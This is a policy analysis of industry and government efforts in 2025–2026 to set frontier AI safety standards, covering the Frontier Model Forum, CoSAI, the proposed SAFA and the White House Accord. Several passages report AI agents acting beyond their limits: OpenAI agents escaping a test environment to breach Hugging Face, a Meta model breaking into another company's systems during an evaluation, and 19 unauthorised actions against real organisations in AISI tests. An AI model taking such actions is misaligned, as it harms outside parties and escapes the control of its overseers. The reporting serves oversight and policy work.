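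The Frontier Model Forum's published admission criteria do not require members to keep their weights private. The forum's *Membership* lists three requirements: the ability to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, a documented safety record, and a commitment to take part and contribute money for at least three years. The first is easier to meet than it sounds, because the FMF counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Z.ai's models trail the closed frontier by less than 12 months, so the company could probably qualify on capability. It would also have to show, among other things, that it has a review process that can delay or stop a release.

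The most practical achievement of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is an information-sharing agreement, which all six members signed in March 2025. It covers attempts to steal or tamper with models, dangerous new capabilities, and flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with the member companies' experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could share and how to protect them legally.

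Sharing within the Frontier Model Forum is voluntary. If Anthropic finds a new jailbreak, it can send it to Meta to try on its own models, but it doesn't have to, and Meta doesn't have to fix anything. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and had used them to improve their models. The update gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members share.

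The agreement did little for Hugging Face in July 2026, because Hugging Face is not a member and the agreement did not require OpenAI to tell anyone that its models had escaped. A Frontier Model Forum (FMF) brief from May 2026 treats incident reporting as a separate activity, in which a company typically informs an authority within a set time. The FMF had not taken on that activity.

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's other output is guidance. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* list had 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. A brief from May 2025 comes closest to a security consensus. It describes an emerging agreement among companies on when a model's biological abilities "may require" further assessment or stronger safeguards, wording that leaves the decision with each company. The Forum also manages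 a research fund that has awarded more than $9 million in two rounds, some of it for a test of whether models can help with practical problems in virology.

This guidance could become a formal standard. In May 2026, INCITS, an American committee for information-technology standards, was drafting a framework for managing risks unique to frontier AI. The FMF's executive director cited the draft in testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 (Meserole, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Companies could ignore the finished standard unless a law or contract required them to follow it.

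Meserole also argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster than setting up new institutions. He runs one of the existing institutions, so he has an interest in saying this. Still, members spent a year agreeing on what they could tell one another, and a new body would have to repeat that process. The FMF planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. Nvidia or xAI could perhaps take part that way without qualifying as members.

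### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced a 22-member Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Its members included Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman, along with the heads of an airline and an oil company, civil rights advocates, a mayor and a governor, according to the department's press release as reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). The board was to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. Fortune (2024) reported that this included protecting power grids, transport and manufacturing from AI-driven attacks. The board had no power to require the measures it recommended.

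Nvidia therefore had a seat on the board, but Meta did not. An Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek described those left out as social media companies such as Meta. If Meta was left out because it was a social media company, its open models were not the reason. ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* covered complaints that the board neglected open-source developers. Those complaints were only partly fair, because IBM's chief executive was a member. IBM and Meta had founded the AI Alliance, a coalition for open AI development. According to ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?*, the alliance began without Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic or OpenAI.

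The board's main product was a voluntary framework on who should be responsible for what when infrastructure operators use AI. The department published it in November 2024. On 20 January 2025, the day the administration changed, the acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, which left the board with no members, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*. In March, the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board by name, along with several others. The January order applied to every committee, so it was hardly a judgement on this one. But it shows conveners how easily a department can end a forum that exists only at its discretion.

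### The Coalition for Secure AI

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) began in July 2024. Its founding sponsors included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. CoSAI's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026) reports that Meta joined in February 2026 and that the coalition has more than 40 partner organisations. If Anthropic and OpenAI are still members, all five rivals in the current dispute have belonged to the same AI security body since before the Hugging Face breach.

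Each sponsor has one vote on CoSAI's governing board, and a technical committee has one more, according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*. Meta and PayPal therefore have equal votes. The board approves official publications, and people from outside the sponsoring companies can contribute to the technical work.

The charter covers theft of models, poisoning of training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads (CoSAI, 2024). It excludes the most divisive subject, the generation of malware and phishing messages, so members cannot write guidance on stopping models from producing them. One workstream does help defenders prepare for AI-assisted attacks, and open and closed developers can support that work equally. The narrow scope may partly explain why all five companies were willing to join.

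CoSAI publishes voluntary guides and tools that are open to anyone. Its recent work is close to what a forum would need on unauthorised actions. A paper from September 2026 treats the AI system as a possible insider threat and puts decisions about what it may access outside the model. CoSAI belongs to OASIS Open, a standards consortium, and governments refer to many OASIS standards when they buy technology. If governments eventually did the same with CoSAI's guidance, developers would have to comply to win those contracts.

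### The offer to the G7 at Évian

On 17 June 2026, about a dozen technology executives had lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France. Demis Hassabis called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Altman wanted an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) cites a source who told CNBC that Amodei proposed cooperation on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and wanted to exclude China.

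These ideas overlap but would need different members. Testing standards could be useful to any country, but an arrangement for sharing models and chips among allies has to exclude some countries. PYMNTS compared the whole proposal to a NATO for AI. Excluding China would leave out Z.ai and the other Chinese developers that had signed the Seoul commitments. Meta's Alexandr Wang attended the lunch, but neither PYMNTS nor Brookings names anyone from Nvidia among the guests.

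The executives' offer had no charter, members or votes. Two weeks later Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept it, provided that they and civil society helped write the standards and that companies had to obey them. Otherwise, Brookings argued, the result would be "only a suggestion, not a standard".

Brookings drew on two precedents from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that don't comply risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets. The Basel Committee writes capital rules for banks, which national regulators then enforce. Central bank governors founded the committee in 1974, though Brookings dates it to the aftermath of the 2008 crisis, when it wrote the Basel III rules. In both cases the penalties come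 from markets and regulators, which already had power over the countries or banks. The executives' standards body would need partners with similar power.

Brookings also wanted the new standards to cover competition, for example by giving other developers access to computing power. That might be good policy, but it would make a security agreement harder to reach. Google could accept a rule on containing agents and still refuse to join a body that might order it to open its infrastructure to rivals.

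### Why no binding standard came out of them

| Body or pledge | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Meta | Nvidia | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | July 2023 | September 2023 | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Founders, July 2023 | May 2024 | Not a member | None |
| Homeland Security board, April 2024 to March 2025 | Members | Not a member | Member | None |
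| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | May 2024 | February 2025 | Zhipu AI in May 2024; MiniMax and 01.AI in February 2025 |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Founding sponsors, July 2024 | February 2026 | Founding sponsor, July 2024 | None among the premier sponsors |
| Évian lunch, June 2026 | Attended | Attended | Not among the named guests | Amodei proposed excluding China |

The quarrel over open weights does not explain much of this record. For its first ten months, the Frontier Model Forum consisted of four companies that mainly sold closed models, and they did not write a binding standard either. This is weak evidence by itself, because ten months is a short time for a new organisation. But the four could have signed a stricter agreement among themselves at any point after Meta joined, and there is no sign that they did.

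A more likely reason is that nobody gave these bodies the job of setting binding rules. The FMF's mandate is to identify good practices, support the development of standards, advance research and share information. The Homeland Security board was set up to advise, and CoSAI to develop guidance and tools. The record is therefore little evidence of whether the rivals would refuse a specific binding rule if someone proposed one.

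The companies also had reason to be wary of costly limits that rivals might not match. By February 2026 Anthropic had shared the FMF's board with OpenAI, Google and Meta for almost two years, yet it still cited the risk that rivals would not match its limits as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. Regular meetings had evidently not given it enough confidence in the others. The FMF publishes no checks on whether members follow its guidance and states no penalty for ignoring it. Legal uncertainty adds to the difficulty. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and sharing information is a smaller step than agreeing to delay a product.

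Governments could have provided the missing enforcement, but they mostly collected promises. The White House and Seoul pledges left enforcement to the companies that signed them, and the Homeland Security board ended before it could develop further. The later laws in California, New York and the European Union mainly require each developer to follow its own framework rather than a common limit.

Membership and subject matter were also badly matched. CoSAI includes both Meta and Nvidia but excludes the misuse questions on which they differ most from the closed developers. The FMF works on misuse but lacks Nvidia. Only the Seoul commitments cover those questions and have both companies and some Chinese developers as signatories, but no organisation supports them.

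A convener could therefore use different bodies for different tasks. CoSAI is the best place to start on containment, because the rivals already belong to it and the subject fits its charter. The FMF has the legal groundwork for sharing information about incidents, but it would have to let Nvidia and others into the agreement and add a duty to report. Neither body is ready to decide when a developer must hold back a model. Both open and closed developers have already made a promise on this in the Seoul commitments, but someone would still have to set a common threshold and check who observes it.

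## The rival proposals of July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026 the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a body for that job, backed by the US government. Nvidia instead organised an alliance to build security tools, and the White House drew up a testing scheme that it declined to publish. In September news broke that the three closed developers were planning a body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Five days later all three signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence alongside Meta, Nvidia and xAI. By December six companies had agreed to a common set of voluntary commitments, but only three of them were behind the most detailed plan for a permanent standards body.

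### What the closed developers asked for

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a memo on regulating frontier AI in the five weeks to mid-July. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, compared the memos and found a good deal of agreement. All three men wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single US-led body that would set standards, certify developers and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. The rules would apply only to a small class of the most capable models.

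The three disagreed about how much power to give Washington. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether a new type of aircraft may fly. Hassabis published his plan on 14 July. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes it as a government-backed standards body that could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, in which an industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. Hassabis's example was FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers.

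Altman wanted consistent federal safety requirements and a body to test and audit AI companies. By September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), he was also arguing that the leading laboratories had to set up a standards body themselves if the government would not support one.

These differences matter most when a company does not want to take part. Suppose Meta trains a model that fails the common test for writing exploits, and wants to publish the weights anyway. Amodei's agency could forbid it, even if Meta objected. A self-regulatory organisation could discipline Meta only if Meta had joined or the government had made membership compulsory. Whether a public-private partnership could bind an unwilling Meta would depend on how much power the government lent the partnership. The closed developers needed Meta's and Nvidia's consent less when they could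 rely on Washington, so the loss of federal support later in the year made that consent more important.

### Nvidia's alliance

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, thirteen days after Hassabis published his plan for a body that could keep a dangerous model off the market. Nvidia instead invited companies to build tools that would protect against such models, and to draft shared guidelines for using them.

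The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, later took over the alliance. This might make it easier for Google or OpenAI to join, because the new host, unlike Nvidia, does not sell chips. The change does not give the alliance authority over its members, and nothing in the design suggests that Nvidia wanted it to have any.

### The unpublished federal tests

The White House had already begun work on its own scheme. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. He had revoked the Biden administration's order on AI 17 months earlier, on his first day back in office (PPC Land, 2026).

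On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to discuss the result. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that these companies agreed to the arrangement and that the administration did not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it from people familiar with the talks.

By their account, a developer may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the finished product. Officials from several parts of the administration then examine it in a high-security environment that logs all access. The company's own employees would have limited access in the meantime, which matters because companies often use unreleased models internally. The June order had already let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the scheme covers,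 and had allowed officials to classify the benchmarks behind the decision. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) instead reports that access begins at least 30 days before release, and that the scheme covers only models with the most advanced hacking abilities.

Nolan's sources also indicated that the scheme leaves out open-weight models. A covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national-security risk, but the framework apparently does not clearly define the last two conditions. The rules discussed at the meeting would therefore not apply to the open releases of Meta and Nvidia, which both attended.

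It is unclear whether this helps open-weight developers. They avoid a month's delay and some paperwork, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that carry a form of government approval. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

The omission poses little risk to the public during the review, because open models trail the closed frontier by roughly four to seven months and nobody is likely to publish an equivalent within 30 days. The risk comes later, when an open model with the same abilities arrives and no official has examined it. Nolan notes that the open-weight releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI worry Washington most.

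Critics who want very different things objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, said a rulebook does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is wary of regulation, saw the beginnings of a secret licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency in charge. A convener may get companies to talk more freely in private, but if the rules themselves stay private, nobody outside can tell whether a company has followed them.

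During the same week, unauthorised actions became a problem for both open and closed developers. Nolan cites a report in The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had misconfigured it, which gave the model internet access. Nolan also reports that AISI, the British testing institute, counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safety filters.

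In both cases an outside tester was running the evaluation when the harm occurred. Most of the 2026 proposals call for more outside testing, and any body that organises it will need containment rules for testers as well as developers.

### From a federal body to SAFA

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had meanwhile started working together on a safety standards body. Their working group had met several times since July, according to etnet, and met again in early September. At that stage the companies hoped the body would have federal oversight. That hope later ended, according to reporting by The Information that Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, and other outlets have relayed.

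The White House considered setting up a public-private regulator for AI and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. Stan writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. Both accounts can be true, since officials may have listened to the two chief executives. Their companies had no seat in the working group but seem to have helped stop the proposal it supported.

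李 reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach a consensus on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. This could mean that the three only had to agree with one another, in which case a small body would be enough, or that they had to get the wider industry to agree, including the two chief executives who had opposed the order. The companies' next steps fit the narrower reading.

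Amodei made his own appeal to the industry on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which set out three steps for slowing AI development. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. ETV Bharat quotes his promise to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's systems on the same terms as employees. The other two steps were coordination among companies on the pace of development and cooperation between countries. An agreement on pace is more demanding for rivals than one on testing, because each would have to slow down while trusting the others to do the same. Amodei also thought the companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law before they could discuss pace.

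Altman supported the essay. Hassabis, by then Alphabet's chief scientist, responded by promoting his July plan again. Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right. Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should answer for its own products.

Musk has also suggested that the leading companies inspect one another's models before release. This would not require a new institution, and the inspectors would understand the models. But each company would have to show its unreleased products to the competitors best able to copy them. An inspector that could delay a rival's launch would profit from finding fault, and two companies could also agree to be lenient with each other. These problems do not rule out the idea, but they are good reasons to give the job to outsiders, as the other proposals do.

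OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave the body's provisional name and reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

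Under 李's proposal, SAFA would support outside testing of models before deployment, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, accredit independent auditors, and spell out how laboratories should carry out the safety promises they have already made. The last task could fix the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own threshold for unacceptable risk. If SAFA defined "unacceptable risk" for its members, outsiders could compare one company's conduct with another's.

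The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some testing for the Commerce Department, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. SAFA could take on extra tests that CAISI can't run, or the two could duplicate each other's work.

The founders seem to have wanted leaders whom both political parties would take seriously. People considered for the senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI. The group had not yet contacted some of these people and may have stopped considering some of them.

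Nobody has explained how SAFA would enforce its standards. The plan is based on FINRA, but Stan notes that it sets out no enforcement powers. Federal law requires brokers to join FINRA, and the three companies had just lost their chance of similar legal backing.

Membership is also undecided, but 李 reports that the founders did not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in the first round. These developers could come under SAFA's standards later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks for judging this, so three closed developers would decide when Meta's models needed checking. That might be soon, since Meta's Muse Spark had already come close to Claude Opus 4.6 in April.

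Some people in the industry worried that SAFA would become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say in the standards. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum had a more basic doubt, that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation to answer public concern about a risk. This criticism has some force because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are half of the forum's six members and could have proposed stricter rules there, though they would have had to win over Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A smaller body lets them avoid that negotiation, but any standard they agree on starts with less support.

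SAFA had probably not launched by early December. One news aggregator reported in October that it had, but better evidence suggests otherwise. Daws (2026) wrote on 8 October, in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, that the head of the government's new AI task force might permit industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation, which would be odd wording if one were already operating. CNA (2026) also does not mention SAFA in its report on a White House meeting with all three founders on 3 December.

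### The Accord

After helping to stop the federal body, Zuckerberg helped produce the alternative, the Accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation he had, and a source told her that he began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg shared the credit, telling reporters that the company leaders had drafted a list of principles (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

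Trump and six executives signed the Accord at the White House on 29 September. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The one-page document starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is very close to the position Zuckerberg had been defending against calls for coordination.

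It then commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July shows what each of them could do:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This includes making sure that models do not break into technical systems. At OpenAI, such monitoring should have caught the agents as they left the test environment.
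2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems. OpenAI's staff missed or failed to act on several early signs, so a team with this job might have noticed that warnings were going unanswered.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls. It could have examined the test environment before the agents found a way out.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

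The companies also promised to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text, including its closing statement that it may make sense to turn these steps into laws or regulations over time.

The four layers are best suited to unauthorised actions. They give much less guidance on when a company should hold back a dangerous model. None sets a threshold or restricts the publication of weights, so Meta could sign and keep releasing open models. The first commitment covers monitoring during deployment, but Meta can monitor only the models on its own servers, not copies that other people have downloaded. An auditor would have to decide whether a company that publishes weights can meet this commitment, or whether its duty ends on the day of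 release.

Two companies can also meet the same commitment in very different ways. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and method, at least until the regular meetings produce something firmer.

The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judged that the commitments went little further than what the companies had already promised. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, had both offered outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It said the agreement to hold regular meetings might be the most important part, because it could let rivals discuss safety with less fear of antitrust law. The commitments may have been a bigger step for Meta, Nvidia and xAI, because none of them belonged to the working group behind SAFA.

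The Accord's signatories include Nvidia and xAI, the two companies missing from the Frontier Model Forum, but not Microsoft and Amazon, which are forum members. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing, as did the heads of the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir. The Accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, which may explain why some of the guests did not sign. It does not easily explain the absence of Microsoft and Amazon, which both met the forum's conditions for membership.

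The White House brought Meta and Nvidia together with the closed developers, first on 4 August and then for the Accord. No company or outside expert seems to have publicly asked for that combination beforehand. Kevin Kirkwood came closest in his remark about Nvidia's alliance, but he wanted the closed developers to join the open side. Meta's chief executive started the talks without waiting for an invitation from the company's rivals. This helps to explain why the widest agreement of the year is also among the least demanding.

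The table compares the designs.

| Proposal | Who convenes it | Who takes part | What it decides | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's federal agency, by mid-July | US government | Every developer of a sufficiently capable model | Whether a model may be released | Law |
| Hassabis's standards body, 14 July | Industry, with US government backing | Frontier developers | Testing standards, certification and access to dangerous models | Public powers or membership rules, depending on its form |
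| Altman's plan, July to September | US government, or the laboratories if it declines | Frontier developers | Common safety requirements, tests and audits | Federal rules or an agreement among companies |
| Open Secure AI Alliance, 27 July | Nvidia, later the Linux Foundation | Nearly 40 companies at launch, without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | Shared security tools and guidelines | Nothing |
| Federal testing framework, 4 August | White House | Developers of certain closed models | Government review before release | Nothing; the text is secret |
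| Amodei's call for coordination, 12 September | Frontier developers, with an antitrust waiver | Frontier developers | The pace of development | Not specified |
| Musk's mutual inspections | Leading companies | Leading companies | Whether a rival's model has safety problems | Not specified |
| SAFA, reported 24 September | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The three founders; Meta not expected in the first round | Tests, incident reports and accreditation of auditors | Not yet decided |
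| The Accord, 29 September | White House | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI | Each company's own controls; common standards later | A voluntary promise |

Only Amodei's agency could have imposed a release limit on an unwilling Meta without a further government decision, and Washington did not take up the proposal. SAFA and the Accord are the two designs that a convener could build on at the end of 2026. Both would have OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write safety standards, but only the Accord would include Meta and Nvidia. If SAFA produces a detailed standard first, its three founders could bring it to the Accord's meetings as a draft, giving Meta and Nvidia a chance to change it before anyone expected them to follow it. The founders could also keep a stricter version for themselves and ask the other signatories to accept a minimum.

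### The task force and the first deadlines

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner and colleagues. He also talked about a committee of "maybe 10 people" that could oversee the effort, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump announces AI committee, renames technology 'super intelligence'* reported, but he named no members.

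On 4 October Trump announced a task force that may have replaced his committee. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* says Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it and leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, the government's head of personnel. VietNamNet's *Ông Trump chọn Giám đốc Tình báo quốc gia Mỹ* relays a Wall Street Journal report that names six more members, including Vice President JD Vance, David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, who was also on SAFA's list of possible leaders. That makes ten people, the same number as on Trump's committee, though this could be a coincidence.

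Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing the government had released by 5 October gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, pointed to finance as an example of regulators working out risk models with the industry. That background may make him more receptive to a self-regulatory organisation like SAFA than the White House had been in the summer.

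The task force's role became clearer at its first meeting, on 15 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House set up the group for 120 days and that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, would lead a working group on carrying out the Accord. Sacks would lead a study of AI risks, and committees would deal with incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would act on any wrongdoing, so the task force would rely on existing laws.

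Incident reporting was the most concrete addition. Michael's job included developing ways for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". SAFA also wanted this work, so a company could eventually face two sets of reporting rules. The Frontier Model Forum's existing agreement on sharing vulnerabilities would be a third channel for some of the same information.

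Open weights, the subject that most divides open and closed developers, were less prominent, and none of the three committees deals with them. Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, named the security of open-weight models as one of his priorities for the task force, along with self-regulation and dialogue with China.

On 3 December members of the task force met representatives of all six companies and gave the Accord its first dates. CNA reports the following milestones from the White House's statement:

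- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces a process for putting internal controls in place, including controls that keep models from getting into technical systems unexpectedly.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls. It also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying with the Accord.

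These dates let outsiders partly check whether companies keep a general promise. By New Year's Day, a journalist could ask Meta or Anthropic to name its auditor, and a company without one would have missed a deadline it agreed to. The commitment to the board meeting is weaker because companies only "aim" to hold it.

The order of the steps is less helpful, because companies have four weeks to hire an auditor but eight to settle the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. An auditor that starts work in January may have to help write those standards, or begin by judging the company against promises that are still vague. The White House describes them as internal standards, so six companies could each meet the January deadline with a different document. CNA's report gives no date for the common standards that the companies had agreed to work on.

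The task force may not last long enough to follow up. If its 120 days run from the first meeting, they end on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the deadline for the board committees to meet.

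## What each company stands to gain or lose

The six companies that signed the Accord run very different businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models, Meta sells advertising and Nvidia sells chips, so a rule that eliminates one company's product line may barely affect another company. Each company's public argument also tends to suit its business. This helps a convener predict which positions a company will defend in a negotiation and which it will give up, though it doesn't make the arguments wrong.

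### What the open-weights letter asked for

Almost all of these companies backed the open letter of 24 July. Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's open-weight model, had just come close to matching American frontier models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with steering the letter and reads it as an attempt to prevent such restrictions.

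In the text that Microsoft published, the signatories asked policymakers for four things: more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, no "premature restrictions" on open models, and care not to confuse distillation with theft. They promised nothing themselves, so a company could sign without publishing any weights, and Google could ask for wider access to computing power without offering any of its own.

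The letter's signatories also conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. They supported rigorous testing, with protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei refused to sign but also opposes a ban on open weights, so none of the six companies publicly wants one. The companies still disagree about when a particular model is too dangerous to publish. The letter doesn't make clear whether a laboratory test can demonstrate a harm, or whether someone has to suffer it first.

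The letter's vagueness made it easy to sign. TechRadar found it general enough to read in several ways. Staying out was also becoming uncomfortable. Google and OpenAI abstained at first, then signed over the following weekend while Anthropic was drawing criticism for not signing. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) points out that even Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, signed.

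Nvidia's alliance asked members to contribute work as well as their names. Among the founding members, according to Shivam, Nvidia contributed a framework for monitoring agents, Hugging Face a safer format for storing models, Microsoft tools that find software bugs, and IBM and Red Hat a way to check updates for tampering. OpenAI and Google would have had to assign engineers to work on tools that competitors could use. OpenAI would also have joined a coalition whose main argument was OpenAI's own breach. Still, membership carried no legal obligation, so the extra burden was modest.

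Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, acknowledged that companies would ask whether sharing was good for them. Tech.eu reports that when someone asked him in October why OpenAI was not a member, he replied that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

By then the alliance's website listed more than 100 companies, but Meta was not among them either. A convener therefore shouldn't assume that an agreement with Nvidia will satisfy Meta. Both companies oppose restrictions on open weights, but for different reasons, and they have different things to lose.

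### Meta

Zuckerberg argues against coordination on the grounds that each developer already has good reasons to be careful. In a 15 September post quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he wrote that customers won't use agents that ignore their instructions and that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. His example was Muse, an agent that can send emails and make purchases. Meta delayed it for several months to make it safer, according to the Associated Press's *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), and did not ask its rivals to wait.

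This argument works best when the customer is the one harmed. If Muse books the wrong flight, its user will notice and may switch to another agent. Customers have less reason to notice when an agent harms a stranger, so the developer must be deterred mainly by fear of a lawsuit. But victims can only sue someone they can identify. If a criminal modifies a downloaded model, the victim may never learn which model it was, as the letter that Meta signed implies. Liability therefore gives Meta a strong reason to make Muse safe and a weaker one to withhold dangerous weights.

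Meta can afford to give models away. PPC Land puts its advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in a single quarter, most of it from Facebook and Instagram. That revenue pays for the computing power behind its AI. Meta's free models also put pressure on the prices of companies that make their money selling access. In August Meta announced that it was publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would publish those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) called these the largest American open models. A strict release limit could interfere with plans like these.

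Zuckerberg also argued in August that the biggest risk from AI is one entity having too much control. He would presumably see a standards body run by three competitors as a step toward that. The Accord avoided this problem by making each company responsible for its own technology. By sponsoring it, he gained a place in the talks on common standards without giving anyone else a say over Meta's releases.

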